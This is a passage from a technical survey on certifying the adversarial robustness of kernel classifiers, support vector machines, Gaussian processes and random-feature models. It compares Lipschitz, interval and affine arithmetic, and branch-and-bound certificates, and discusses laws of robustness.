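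Applying the slope limit separately at each distance from the input, as in the combined slope-and-curvature certificate, further increases the certified radius. The slope at distance $t$ is at most $L_j(t)$, so the score difference falls by at most $\int_0^r L_j(t)\,dt$ within radius $r$. The theorem uses the larger bound $rL_j(r)$. With both changes, the certified radius is 1.30.

Neither change reduces the number of pairs. With 60,000 training points, there are 1.8 billion pairs for every rival class and every radius tried. Because this takes so much computation, Hein and Andriushchenko computed kernel guarantees only for their best parameter settings. Support vector machines take less computation to certify because many of their coefficients are zero, so only the remaining training points, the support vectors, enter the sum.

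### Kernel and network guarantees on MNIST

Hein and Andriushchenko trained Gaussian kernel classifiers on the 60,000 MNIST training digits and compared them with neural networks that had one hidden layer of 1,024 units. For each test image, they computed the guarantee and ran an attack. The attack replaces the scores with linear approximations at the image and finds the smallest change that alters the decision while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1.

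On the digits shown, the attack needed larger changes to fool the kernel classifiers than to fool ordinary networks. The images that fooled the kernel classifiers resembled the new class, whereas the original digit was still easy to recognise in those that fooled the networks. On one digit, the attack needed a Euclidean change of only 1.1 or 1.2 to fool the networks with standard regularisation.

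Yet the kernel classifiers had weaker guarantees than the networks. Hein and Andriushchenko think the most likely reason is the loose pairwise bound, which is plausible given how loose that bound is even with only three bumps. The kernel classifiers may also be less robust than the attack suggests, since the attack's linear approximation can miss a nearby decision boundary.

They also measured how much the local constant helps, but only for the networks. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, the guarantee from a global constant averaged 13% of the local one. The paper's claim that local guarantees are up to eight times better comes from this result. On MNIST the lowest figure was 21%, and for a network without any regularisation it was 69%. The global constant was the product of layer norms, which is a crude bound, so part of the gain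 may come from a tighter calculation and not from restricting the constant to a ball.

### The cross-Lipschitz penalty

The theorem suggests training a classifier to have large margins and small slope differences. The training loss already rewards large margins. For the slopes, Hein and Andriushchenko add the penalty

$$\Omega(f)=\frac1n\sum_{r=1}^{n}\ \frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{j,k}\big\|\nabla(f_j-f_k)(x_r)\big\|^2,$$

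which averages the squared slope differences over the $n$ training points. Adding the same function to every class score changes neither the penalty nor the cross-entropy loss, just as it leaves the decisions unchanged.

For a kernel machine, the training problem stays convex, so every local minimum is global. The gradients are linear in the coefficients $\alpha$, so each term of the penalty is the squared length of a linear function of $\alpha$, which is convex. The cross-entropy loss is also convex. This argument fails for a neural network because the gradients also depend on the hidden weights.

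The usual penalty for kernel machines is the squared RKHS norm. For the Gaussian kernel, this norm also penalises higher derivatives, which Hein and Andriushchenko consider irrelevant to robustness. On MNIST, the kernel classifier trained with their alternative penalty had a lower test error than the one trained with the RKHS penalty, and the attack needed larger changes to the images to fool it.

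The results for networks were more mixed. On MNIST the penalty improved the guarantees at similar or better accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it did not clearly improve them, and on a set of German traffic signs dropout gave considerably better accuracy with only slightly weaker guarantees. For a deep residual network on CIFAR-10, the attack needed changes two to three times as large with the penalty as with dropout or weight decay. The penalty also slightly reduced that network's accuracy and made training take about ten times as long, and no guarantee was available for the network.

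The penalty controls slopes only at the training points. It does not guarantee anything about the slope at a new input or elsewhere in the ball around that input, so each test input still needs its own certificate.

### Bounding each kernel value

A cheaper approach skips the slopes and bounds the kernel values themselves. If $d_j$ is the distance from the input to training point $x_j$, a perturbation of length $r$ changes that distance by at most $r$. For a Gaussian kernel, the score therefore stays above

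$$\sum_{\alpha_j>0}\alpha_j\,e^{-(d_j+r)^2/2\sigma^2}\;-\sum_{\alpha_j<0}|\alpha_j|\,e^{-\max(0,\,d_j-r)^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

Computing the distances takes one pass over the support vectors. Bisection then finds the largest $r$ at which the bound is positive, which is 1.26 in the example. The bound is loose because it allows the input to move towards both negative bumps at once, although they lie on opposite sides. With only one negative bump, it would be exact.

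The same idea gives a closed form for the Laplacian kernel $\exp(-\|x-y\|_1)$, for which the RKHS-norm certificate was so weak. A perturbation whose 1-norm is at most $t$ multiplies every kernel value by a factor between $e^{-t}$ and $e^{t}$. Let $P$ be the sum of the positive terms of the score at the input and $N$ the absolute value of the sum of the negative ones. Without an intercept, a positive decision is stable within

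$$t=\tfrac12\ln\frac{P}{N}.$$

In the earlier case of 10,000 separated training points with coefficients of $\pm1$, the RKHS norm certified a 1-norm radius of 0.00005. If a positive training point is at least 20 away from all the others, then $P$ is at least 1 and $N$ is at most 0.00002 at that point. The formula then certifies a radius of at least 5.3 there, about 100,000 times as large.

The formula does much worse when many positive and negative bumps overlap, because $P$ and $N$ are then nearly equal. The closed form for the Gaussian kernel shows the same effect. If all support vectors lie at distance $d$, the certified Euclidean radius is $\sigma^2\ln(P/N)/(2d)$, provided this is less than $d$.

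### Interval and affine arithmetic for support vector machines

*Robustness Verification of Support Vector Machines* (Ranzato and Zanella, 2019) applies interval arithmetic to whole support vector machines. Its tool, SAVer, takes a box of inputs, usually a maximum-norm ball clipped to the permitted pixel range, and computes a range for the score. For a Gaussian kernel, it bounds each squared coordinate difference, sums the bounds and applies the exponential. It handles linear and polynomial kernels in a similar way, and it rounds every bound outwards to allow for floating-point error in the verifier.

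As with random features, interval arithmetic bounds each term of the score under its own worst-case perturbation, even though all the terms share the same perturbation. This problem is severe in a kernel machine because every input coordinate occurs once per support vector.

An affine form keeps track of where the variation comes from. It writes a coordinate between 4 and 6 as $5+\epsilon_1$, where $\epsilon_1$ is an unknown number between $-1$ and 1. Subtracting this form from itself gives exactly 0, whereas interval arithmetic gives a range from $-2$ to 2. Sums and multiples of affine forms are exact, but a product leaves a quadratic remainder. Ordinary affine arithmetic introduces a new symbol for each remainder, which would mean at least one extra symbol per support vector. SAVer uses reduced affine forms,

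$$a_0+\sum_{i=1}^{d}a_i\epsilon_i+a_r\epsilon_r,$$

in which one additional symbol $\epsilon_r$ collects all the remainders. The length of the expression then stays the same throughout the calculation.

Ranzato and Zanella illustrate the difference with two inputs and a polynomial kernel of degree 2. The classifier has four support vectors, $(8,7)$, $(10,-4)$, $(8,1)$ and $(9,-5)$. At the input $(5,1)$ each coordinate may change by up to 1. Interval arithmetic computes a range for the score from $-9.23$ to 12.74, which proves nothing. Affine arithmetic gives

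$$1.635-0.681\,\epsilon_1+0.001\,\epsilon_2+0.753\,\epsilon_r,$$

which runs from 0.20 to 3.07. The score is always positive, so the decision is stable.

This calculation wrongly takes the smallest value of each squared remainder at the corners of the box, although the remainder is zero in the middle. With the correct minimum, the range is about 0.13 to 3.25, which is still positive, so the conclusion stands.

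The example also has a simpler solution. Multiplying out the four squares and collecting terms gives approximately

$$3.33-0.065\,x_1^2-0.028\,x_1x_2+0.069\,x_2^2.$$

In this form, plain interval arithmetic gives a range from about 0.6 to 2.6, because the large terms that had made the range too wide cancel before any interval enters the calculation. Ranzato and Zanella use the same approach for linear kernels, where summing the support vectors first makes interval arithmetic exact. For a degree-2 kernel on 784 pixels, the expanded form has about 308,000 quadratic coefficients, which is manageable, but a Gaussian kernel has no finite expansion of this kind.

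Affine forms do not always give tighter bounds than intervals. For $(1+2x_1-x_2)^2-\tfrac14(2+x_1+x_2)^2$ with both inputs in $[-1,1]$, intervals give the range $[-4,16]$ and affine forms give $[-6,14]$. Both ranges are valid, so the true values lie in their overlap, $[-4,14]$. SAVer therefore runs both methods and intersects the results.

### Several classes and the loss of completeness

SAVer certifies classifiers that choose among several classes by voting. Scikit-learn trains one two-class machine for every pair of classes (45 for the ten digits) and predicts the class with the most votes. If SAVer can prove that a machine votes for the same class everywhere in the box, that vote is certain. Otherwise, either class might receive it. SAVer certifies the input if the predicted class has more certain votes than any other class could get.

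For two classes and a linear kernel, SAVer is complete. The interval bound is exact, and when it fails, setting each pixel to one end of its range according to the sign of its weight produces an adversarial example. With more classes, where two-class machines vote, SAVer is incomplete even if every two-class verifier is perfect. Ranzato and Zanella construct a case with five classes and two possible inputs in which class 1 wins with three votes both times. Two of those votes come from the same machines at both inputs, but the third comes from a different machine each time. Because the verifier does not track which votes occur together, it finds only two certain votes for class 1 and up to four possible votes for class 5.

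A similar loss occurs when each class has its own score and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. Suppose the scores of two classes are 3 and 2 at one input and 1 and 0.5 at another. The first class scores higher both times, but the ranges 1 to 3 and 0.5 to 2 overlap, so separate bounds on the two scores cannot certify the prediction. Bounding the difference between the scores directly avoids this particular error. The difference is also a kernel machine, and its coefficients are the differences between the coefficients of the two classes.

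### SAVer's results

Verification time grows in proportion to the number of support vectors. Interval analysis took a few milliseconds per image. Affine analysis needed more work per support vector, and that work grew slightly faster than the number of pixels, but the analysis never took more than half a second per image.

Ranzato and Zanella tested linear kernels, Gaussian kernels, and polynomial kernels of degrees 2, 3 and 9 on the images in the 10,000-image MNIST test set that the classifier labeled correctly. The Gaussian kernel had the largest share of provably stable images. Affine forms certified considerably more images than intervals did.

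They give exact percentages for the first 100 test images. The Gaussian-kernel support vector machine was provably stable on every correctly classified image up to a change of 0.03 per pixel, or nearly 8 of 255 grey levels. For the degree-9 polynomial kernel, the share of such images that were provably stable fell from 100% at 0.005 to 96.7% at 0.03. The steps between the percentages imply about 90 correctly classified images, so three were not provably stable at 0.03. The test is too small to distinguish a true rate of 100% from one of, say, 98%. The percentages exclude misclassified images, so they are higher than the certified accuracy.

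The share of certified images fell as the training set grew, which Ranzato and Zanella attribute to overfitting. Another possible reason is that larger training sets usually produce more support vectors, each of which adds slack to the bound. The classifier might therefore be just as robust as before but harder to certify.

SAVer could much less often prove that the machine's answer stays the same throughout the box for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. Misclassified images therefore seem to lie closer to a decision boundary, although loose bounds may again explain some of the difference.

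Fewer images were provably stable on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, than on MNIST. The gap was also large when the adversary could replace only a frame of pixels around the edge. MNIST images are almost empty at the edges, while the clothes in Fashion-MNIST often reach the border.

### Gaussian process classifiers

After training, a Gaussian process classifier assigns each input $x$ a normal distribution over scores, with mean $\mu(x)$ and variance $\Sigma(x)$. To get a class probability, it passes the scores through an S-shaped link function and averages over this distribution. The mean is usually a kernel machine, $\mu(x)=\sum_j t_j\,k(x,x_j)$.

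*Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (Blaas, Cardelli and colleagues, 2020) computes the lowest and highest class probability over a region of inputs. The method first bounds the mean and variance, then derives bounds on the probability and refines them by branch and bound. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes* (Patanè, Blaas and colleagues, 2021) extends the method from the Gaussian kernel to most other smooth kernels, and to regression.

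Bounding the mean is often enough to certify the decision alone. With two classes and a symmetric link function, such as the logistic function, the probability of the first class exceeds one half exactly when the mean is positive. The variance affects the classifier's confidence but not which class it chooses. Bounding the variance also takes more computation. With $n$ training points and $d$ inputs, bounding the mean takes time proportional to $n$, while an upper bound on the variance requires a convex quadratic program in $n+d$ variables and a lower bound requires $2n+1$ linear programs.

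The bound on the mean works for any Gaussian kernel machine, including a support vector machine. The Gaussian kernel is a decaying exponential in the squared distance $q=\|x-x_j\|^2$. A straight line in $q$ can bound it from below for each positive coefficient and from above for each negative one. The sum of these lines, weighted by the coefficients, gives a lower bound that is quadratic in $x$ and has the same curvature in every direction. Its minimum over a box or a Euclidean ball has a closed form.

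This quadratic function uses the same $x$ for all training points, so opposing effects can cancel, which separate bounds on the kernel values don't allow. In the three-bump example, the bound now accounts for the fact that moving towards one negative bump means moving away from the other, and it recovers the true distance almost exactly.

The table also gives estimates for a machine of more realistic size, with 700 support vectors. Each support vector is 10 units from the input and from every other support vector. The bandwidth is 5, and the coefficients are equal in magnitude, with 55% of them positive.

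| Certificate | Three bumps | 700 support vectors |
|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm, angle form | 0.62 | 1.35 |
| Cross-Lipschitz, published pairwise bound | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| Cross-Lipschitz, with both improvements | 1.30 | 0.9 |
| Each kernel value separately | 1.26 | 0.25 |
| Lines in the squared distance | 1.49 | 1.28 |

The RKHS norm does well in the larger machine because wide, overlapping bumps of opposite sign largely cancel, keeping the norm small. The separate bounds are poor there because they do not account for this cancellation. Only the lines do well in both cases. These support vectors are spread more evenly than real data, whose classes form clusters, so the figures show how the methods differ but do not predict what they would certify on a real dataset.

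### Branch and bound for Gaussian processes

Blaas and colleagues compute a lower bound on the minimum class probability in a region by dividing the range of possible scores into intervals. For each interval, they multiply the lowest value of the link function by the lowest probability of the score falling there that the bounds on mean and variance allow, then add up the products. If the link function is the normal distribution function, a closed formula replaces this step. The algorithm also evaluates the classifier at a few points in the region to get an upper bound on the same minimum. If the two bounds are too far apart, it splits the region in two and repeats the calculation on each half.

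Blaas and colleagues prove that the gap falls below any chosen tolerance after finitely many splits, so the method is complete up to that tolerance. The bounds are valid at every stage, so stopping early still gives a sound result. In the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of inputs that the adversary can change. With more than two classes, it also grows exponentially with the number of classes.

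The experiments are correspondingly small. One dataset has 1,200 synthetic two-dimensional points. Another has 4,601 emails for spam classification, described by 11 of the original 57 features. The third has 8,403 MNIST images of the digits 3 and 8, reduced to 14 by 14 pixels. The adversary could change only a few selected pixels in these images, at most ten in the timing tests.

Blaas and colleagues measured run times on 50 of these images with a tolerance of 0.025 in the class probability. When each selected pixel could change by 0.25, the average time grew from under 5 seconds for a few pixels to almost 250 seconds for more than seven. When each could change by 0.125, ten pixels took only a few seconds. The method is far too slow to certify all 196 pixels of an image at once unless the first bounds are already tight enough.

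In three of the four illustrated cases, a gradient-based attack failed to find an adversarial example although the verifier showed that one existed. For the artificial point, the gradient led away from the decision boundary, so a larger budget did not help. On both MNIST images, the attack failed even when it could change the selected pixels by their full range. It succeeded only on the email, where the classifier was close to linear.

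The training method also affected how far the class probability could move within a region. The exact distribution of the scores is intractable, so software approximates it. Blaas and colleagues compared the Laplace approximation, which is fitted around the most probable scores, with expectation propagation, which matches the distribution more globally. Averaged over 50 test points, expectation propagation reduced the movement by a factor of about five on the artificial data and the digits, but the reduction was much smaller on the emails. Expectation propagation also came closer to a reference distribution computed by extensive sampling.

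A classifier whose output moves less does not necessarily have a larger certified radius. If it always outputs 0.5, its output never moves, but its decisions are worthless. Comparing these movements is more relevant to someone who uses the probabilities than to someone who needs stable decisions.

Patanè and colleagues cover Matérn, rational quadratic and periodic kernels, sums and products of these, and spectral kernels, which are built from cosines. Their construction requires a smooth function of the coordinate differences, so it excludes the Laplacian kernel. They also analyse sparse Gaussian processes, which summarise the training data by a smaller set of points. Robustness generally increased with more training data when the size of that set was fixed.

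### One bound for every confident input

All the certificates above apply to one input at a time. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (Smith et al., 2019) instead derives a bound that holds for every confidently classified input at once. The bound is for two classes and an adversary who may change only a limited number of input coordinates, each to any value in the permitted range.

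For example, suppose that changing a single coordinate can move the mean score by at most 0.3 anywhere in the input space. To turn a confident positive decision, with a score of at least 1, into a confident negative one, with a score of at most $-1$, the adversary must move the score by at least 2, which requires changing at least seven coordinates. The calculation does not depend on any particular input, so it also covers inputs that arrive after the model is deployed.

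Such a bound has the same weakness as a global Lipschitz constant, because the most sensitive place in the input space determines the result for all inputs. It is also weaker than the certificates above, which rule out any change of decision, because it allows a confident decision to change to an uncertain one on the other side of the boundary. That is acceptable if the system refers uncertain cases to a person.

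Blaas and colleagues object that Smith and colleagues use only the mean and ignore the variance. Ignoring the variance does not change the decision when there are two classes and the link function is symmetric. It does matter if "confident" refers to the class probability, because a larger variance makes that probability less extreme for the same mean.

The table compares the methods for certifying individual inputs, where $n$ is the number of support vectors and $d$ the number of input coordinates.

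| Method | Norm | Kernel | Cost per input | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RKHS norm | Euclidean; 1-norm for the Laplacian kernel | Gaussian, Laplacian and others with a known kernel distance | One evaluation of the score | No |
| Cross-Lipschitz theorem with pairwise bound | Euclidean | Gaussian | About $n^2$ pairs per rival class and radius | No |
| Separate bounds on kernel values | Euclidean or 1-norm | Gaussian, Laplacian | $n$ distances | No |
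| SAVer | Maximum norm, or any box | Linear, polynomial, Gaussian | About $nd\log d$ steps with affine forms; under 0.5 seconds on MNIST | Only for linear kernels with two classes |
| Lines in the squared distance, without splitting | Euclidean or maximum norm | Gaussian | $n$ distances per radius, plus one weighted sum of the support vectors | No |
| Gaussian process branch and bound | Any region that boxes can cover | Most smooth kernels | Exponential in the number of changeable inputs | Yes, up to a tolerance |

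## What results about kernels and very large models say about a given classifier

Two kinds of theorem about random features are easy to mistake for certificates. Approximation theorems bound the difference between a sampled model and the kernel machine it approximates, so one might try to use the kernel machine's certificate for the sampled model. Asymptotic theorems describe how sensitive a typical model becomes as the numbers of training points, input coordinates and features grow.

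### Carrying a certificate over from the kernel machine

Let $f$ be the kernel machine's score and $\hat f$ the sampled model's, and suppose that the two differ by at most $\Delta$ at every point of the perturbation set. If $f$ is positive at the input, the sampled model keeps its decision whenever

$$f(x)>\Delta\quad\text{for every }x\text{ in the perturbation set},$$

because then $\hat f(x)\ge f(x)-\Delta>0$. Both conditions must hold throughout the set. Comparing the two scores at the input alone is not enough, and neither is the kernel machine's ordinary certificate, which proves only that $f$ stays above zero. Near the edge of the certified ball, $f$ may be tiny, and an error of any size could then change the sign.

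One therefore has to certify $f-\Delta$ instead of $f$. For a Gaussian kernel, the angle argument adapts easily. With $m=f(x_0)/\|f\|$, the radius becomes

$$r=\sigma\sqrt{-2\ln\cos\big(\arcsin m-\arcsin(\Delta/\|f\|)\big)},$$

which is the earlier formula when $\Delta=0$ and shrinks to zero as $\Delta$ approaches the score.

The next step is to find $\Delta$. Let $\hat k(x,y)=z(x)\cdot z(y)$ be the sampled kernel, and let $\eta$ be the largest difference between $\hat k$ and $k$ over the relevant inputs. If both models have the same coefficients $\alpha_j$, then

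$$|f(x)-\hat f(x)|\le\eta\sum_j|\alpha_j|.$$

A small kernel error can thus become a large score error if there are many support vectors.

### Approximating the kernel and approximating the trained model

In practice the coefficients also differ, because training on the sampled features solves a slightly different problem. For kernel ridge regression one can bound the effect. Let $G$ and $\hat G$ be the exact and sampled matrices of kernel values between the $n$ training points, $y$ the labels and $\gamma$ the regularisation strength. The coefficients are $\alpha=(G+\gamma I)^{-1}y$ and $\hat\alpha=(\hat G+\gamma I)^{-1}y$, and subtracting gives

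$$\hat\alpha-\alpha=(\hat G+\gamma I)^{-1}(G-\hat G)\,\alpha.$$

The matrix $G-\hat G$ has norm at most $n\eta$ and the paired feature vector has length 1, so the changed coefficients move the score by at most $n\eta\|\alpha\|/(2\sqrt\gamma)$, in addition to the error above. With 700 training points, coefficients of $\pm1$ and $\gamma=1$, this term is 13 times as large as the first one.

Any training method that penalises the squared length of the weights produces a sampled model of the form $\sum_j\hat\alpha_j\,\hat k(x,x_j)$. One can compare this model with the exact kernel machine that has the same coefficients $\hat\alpha_j$, even though nobody trained that machine. Because the coefficients are the same, the two models differ only through the error in approximating the exact kernel $k$ by $\hat k$.

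Results on test error are much more favourable. *On Kernel Derivative Approximation with Random Fourier Features* (Szabó and Sriperumbudur, 2018) cites a proof that kernel ridge regression can attain a generalisation error of order $1/\sqrt n$ with about $\sqrt n\log n$ random features. For 60,000 training digits, that is about 2,700 features, ignoring constants. This is a good reason to expect an accurate model, but an error averaged over inputs does not give a value for $\Delta$.

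### Uniform bounds on the kernel error

A transfer needs a bound on the kernel error that holds for all pairs of inputs in a region at once. Rahimi and Recht proved the original one. Sriperumbudur and Szabó (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Random Fourier Features*, restate it more precisely for the paired form. For a Gaussian kernel, $D$ frequencies and a region of diameter $\ell$, the probability that the largest error reaches $\eta$ is at most

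$$C\left(\frac{\ell\sqrt d}{\sigma\eta}\right)^{2d/(d+2)}\exp\left(-\frac{D\eta^2}{4(d+2)}\right).$$

*Random Fourier Signature Features* (2023) notes that the constant $C$ is at most 66. The proof covers the region with a fine net of points, bounds the error at each point, and then limits how fast the error can vary between points. The number of points in the net grows exponentially with $d$, so the bound gets worse in high dimensions.

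Sriperumbudur and Szabó also found and corrected gaps in the original proof. One was that the proof treated the error of the cosine-with-phase form as a function of $x-y$ alone, although the nuisance term depends on $x+y$.

Their own theorem improves the rate. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest error is below $\big(h+\sqrt{2\ln(1/\delta)}\big)/\sqrt D$, where

$$h=32\sqrt{2d\ln(2\ell+1)}+32\sqrt{2d\ln(\sqrt d/\sigma+1)}+16\sqrt{2d/\ln(2\ell+1)}.$$

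The error falls as $1/\sqrt D$ and grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the diameter. Earlier results in probability theory show that neither rate can be improved. Solving the older bound directly for $D$ gives a feature count that already grows only logarithmically with $\ell$, so the new theorem saves a factor of $\log(1/\eta)$. Sriperumbudur and Szabó instead compare it with a count proportional to $\ell^2$, which comes from a loose rearrangement of the older bound.

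The region must be bounded because, for the Gaussian kernel, no finite number of frequencies gives a small error over the whole input space. The kernel decays to zero with distance, while a finite sum of cosines keeps returning close to its maximum. Both bounds also require a finite mean squared frequency, so they do not apply to the Laplacian kernel. A transfer would be most useful for that kernel, because the exact machine can have a far larger certificate than its sampled version.

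### How many frequencies the transfer needs

The machine with 700 support vectors from the previous section has coefficients of $\pm1$, a bandwidth of 5 and now 784 input coordinates. Its score at the input is 9.47 and its RKHS norm is 35.6, which gives a certified radius of 1.35. The coefficients' absolute values add up to 700, so the kernel error $\eta$ must stay below $9.47/700\approx0.0135$ for any certified radius to transfer. If we allow for an approximation error of half the score, $\eta$ can be as large as 0.0068, and the radius falls to 0.68.

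The relevant region contains the ball and all support vectors, and has a diameter of about 11. The table lists the number of frequencies needed for a 99% probability of success as the requirements get weaker.

| Requirement | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Every kernel value within 0.0068 over the region, by Sriperumbudur and Szabó's theorem | 410 billion |
| The same, by Rahimi and Recht's bound | 1.9 billion |
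| The 700 kernel values at the input alone, by Hoeffding's inequality | 520,000 |
| The score at the input alone within half its value, by a normal approximation | 160 |

The theorem with the better rate requires over 200 times as many frequencies as the older bound, because of its factors of 32. It would require fewer only for errors below about $e^{-3000}$. Even with the older bound, storing the frequency matrix in single precision would take almost 6 terabytes. With 5,000 frequencies, the older bound guarantees only that the kernel error is below about 3, which is useless because the error can never exceed 2.

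The last row shows that the score is much easier to approximate than these bounds suggest. Errors in the 700 kernel values partly cancel in the sum, but the bound adds their absolute values. With 5,000 frequencies and the same coefficients, the standard error of the score is 0.33, or 3.5%. That error is for a single point, whereas a certificate must hold at every point in the ball.

Certifying the sampled model directly avoids this problem. Its weight vector has a length close to the RKHS norm, and the angle certificate for paired features gives a radius of about 0.96 with 5,000 frequencies and 1.12 with 20,000. This is more than the transfer achieves with 1.9 billion frequencies. The proof also has no failure probability once the frequencies are fixed. The direct radius approaches 1.35 as the number of frequencies grows, so certifying through the kernel machine has no advantage here.

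### Slopes are harder to approximate than scores

Two functions can have similar values and very different slopes. In the example, the kernel machine's gradient at the input has length 2.9. With 5,000 frequencies, the sampled gradient typically differs from it by a vector of length 2.0, although the scores differ by only 3.5%. The gradients differ more because they have 784 coordinates, each with its own sampling error, and these errors add up.

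Most of this error is perpendicular to the true gradient, so the sampled gradient has a typical length of about 3.5. If both functions were linear, the decision boundary would be 3.3 away for the kernel machine and 2.7 away for the sampled model. A user who checked only that the two models give similar scores would miss this difference.

Sriperumbudur and Szabó proved that random Fourier features approximate kernel derivatives at the same rate as kernel values when the frequencies are bounded, which excludes the Gaussian kernel. For unbounded frequencies, their error bound was weaker and grew in proportion to the diameter. Szabó and Sriperumbudur later proved that derivatives can have the same rate as kernel values for unbounded frequencies too, if the tails of the frequency distribution are light enough. They checked this condition for a one-dimensional Gaussian kernel and found that it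 holds for first and second derivatives but fails for third and fourth derivatives. Kernels whose frequency density falls like $e^{-w^{2q}}$ satisfy it for derivatives up to order $2q$.

The restriction doesn't matter here, because slope and curvature certificates use only first and second derivatives, but the constants are a problem. In the example, no first partial derivative of the kernel exceeds 0.12, and the theorem guarantees an error below 0.12 only with roughly 70 million frequencies. That guarantee is for one partial derivative of the kernel, before multiplying by the coefficients or combining the 784 coordinates.

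### The universal law of robustness

Asymptotic theorems do not compare a sampled model with a kernel machine. They ask how steep a model must be if it has fitted its training data in a certain way. The most general answer comes from Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. Fitting $n$ noisy labels usually takes about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a smooth function takes about $nd$. More precisely, a model with $p$ parameters whose training error is below the noise level must have a Lipschitz constant of at least order

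$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

for inputs scaled to have length about 1, up to logarithmic factors.

*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) lists the assumptions of the theorem. The labels must contain noise that no function of the input can predict. The model's output must lie between $-1$ and $1$ and depend smoothly on its parameters, whose size may grow at most polynomially with $n$ and $d$. The inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that every smooth function is nearly constant on most of the data. Specifically, a function with Lipschitz constant $L$ must deviate from its mean by $t$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$, for some constant $c$. Suitably scaled Gaussian inputs and points spread evenly over a sphere have this property.

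The proof is a counting argument. Suppose the noisy labels are 0 and 1. By isoperimetry, if a function has Lipschitz constant $L$, then either the set of inputs where it is near 0 or the set where it is near 1 has probability at most about $e^{-d/L^2}$. The chance that one fixed function fits $n$ random labels is therefore around $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent about $e^p$ noticeably different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least of order $nd/L^2$. This means $L$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, which is the law.

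The law covers cosine features of either form, since the frequencies are fixed before training and the score depends smoothly on the trained weights. Clipping the output to the required range does not increase the model's Lipschitz constant. A paired model with 5,000 frequencies has 10,000 trained weights. If its training error on 60,000 noisily labelled 784-pixel images were below the noise level, the law would imply a Lipschitz constant of around 69, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

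That would limit the global slope certificate, but it would not show that any given input is close to the decision boundary. The law also does not apply to a model whose regularisation keeps the training error above the noise level, or to data without label noise. It gives only a necessary condition for smoothness, so a model with $nd$ or more parameters is not guaranteed to be smooth.

*The Price of Robustness* (2026) extends the law of robustness from regression to classifiers and concludes that stable classifiers also need more parameters than fitting requires. It also explains why the original proof needs isoperimetry. The usual concentration inequality for bounded variables does not depend on the dimension, and isoperimetry improves on it only for Lipschitz constants below about $\sqrt d$. The law's bound on the Lipschitz constant equals $\sqrt d$ when $p=n$, so the law adds most for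 models with between $n$ and $nd$ parameters. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) addresses the law's limit on parameter size by studying networks with one hidden layer and arbitrarily large weights.

### Results specific to random features

Three other papers study random features directly: Hassani and Javanmard's, which contains the limit theorem for adversarial training mentioned earlier; *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (Dohmatob and Bietti, 2022); and *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness* (Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli, 2023). They differ in nearly every assumption, as the table shows.

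| Work | Inputs and labels | Activation | Training | Measure of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bubeck and Sellke | Isoperimetric inputs, noisy labels | Any | Any that brings the squared error below the noise level | Global Lipschitz constant |
| Bombari and colleagues | Centred inputs of length $\sqrt d$ with a form of isoperimetry, noisy labels | Smooth, with a derivative whose Gaussian mean is not zero | Squared loss, fitted exactly with the smallest weights | Gradient length times input length, at a new input |
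| Hassani and Javanmard | Gaussian inputs, linear target plus noise | ReLU shifted to have mean zero | Adversarial training with squared loss | Expected squared error under the worst Euclidean perturbation |
| Dohmatob and Bietti | Gaussian inputs, quadratic target without noise | Described by its expansion in Hermite polynomials | Squared loss with unlimited data | Root mean square gradient |

None of the three random-feature analyses uses a classification loss, and none of the four measures is a certified radius.

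### Why exact fitting makes random features sensitive

The universal law becomes trivial once a model has many more than $nd$ parameters, because the lower bound then drops below 1. Bombari and colleagues found that random feature models still do not become robust, however many features they have. They measured the sensitivity, $\|z\|\,\|\nabla f(z)\|$ at a new input $z$, which estimates how much the score changes if the adversary can alter the input by a fixed fraction of its length. Under their assumptions, the sensitivity is at least of order $n^{1/6}$ with probability approaching 1.

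The argument has three steps. First, the model fits the label noise exactly, and this noise is independent of the inputs. The sensitivity is therefore at least half the noise's standard deviation times $\|z\|\,\|A\|_F$, where $A$ is the matrix that turns the training labels into the gradient at $z$ and $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Second, $A$ splits into a part that depends only on the training data and an "interaction matrix", which measures how the features' slopes at $z$ line up with the features of the training points.

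Third, the size of the interaction matrix is approximately

$$\big(\mathbb E[\phi'(\rho)]\big)^2\,\frac{D\sqrt n}{\sqrt d},$$

where $\phi$ is the activation, $\rho$ a standard normal number and $D$ the number of features. Dividing by the size of the training part, about $Dn/d$ when $n$ is at least $d$, cancels $D$. Multiplying by $\|z\|=\sqrt d$ then leaves a sensitivity of order $d/\sqrt n$. This is why more features do not help.

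The sixth root, $n^{1/6}$, is the weakest value of $d/\sqrt n$ within the range the theorem permits. The theorem assumes that $n$ is much smaller than $d^{3/2}$, so $d$ is larger than $n^{2/3}$ and $d/\sqrt n$ is larger than $n^{1/6}$. For a fixed number of input coordinates, $d/\sqrt n$ falls as $n$ grows, so the theorem does not imply that collecting more data of the same kind makes a model more sensitive.

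The permitted range of training set sizes $n$ is also narrow. For 784-pixel images, $d^{3/2}$ is about 22,000, so the 60,000 MNIST training digits fall outside it. The number of features must be much larger than both $n$ and $d$, and the model must fit every label exactly. A ridge-regularised model with 5,000 frequencies does not meet these conditions.

Bombari and colleagues compared the activations $\tanh t$ and $t^2$ in experiments with 400 to 1,600 training points. On Gaussian data with 1,000 coordinates, the sensitivity levelled off for $\tanh$ as the number of features grew, but kept falling for $t^2$, whose derivative averages zero over a standard Gaussian. The activation had a similar effect on two-class versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. However, $t^2$ gives the same value for $x$ and $-x$, so a model built from such features cannot represent a linear trend, and some of its lower sensitivity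 may come with a loss of accuracy.

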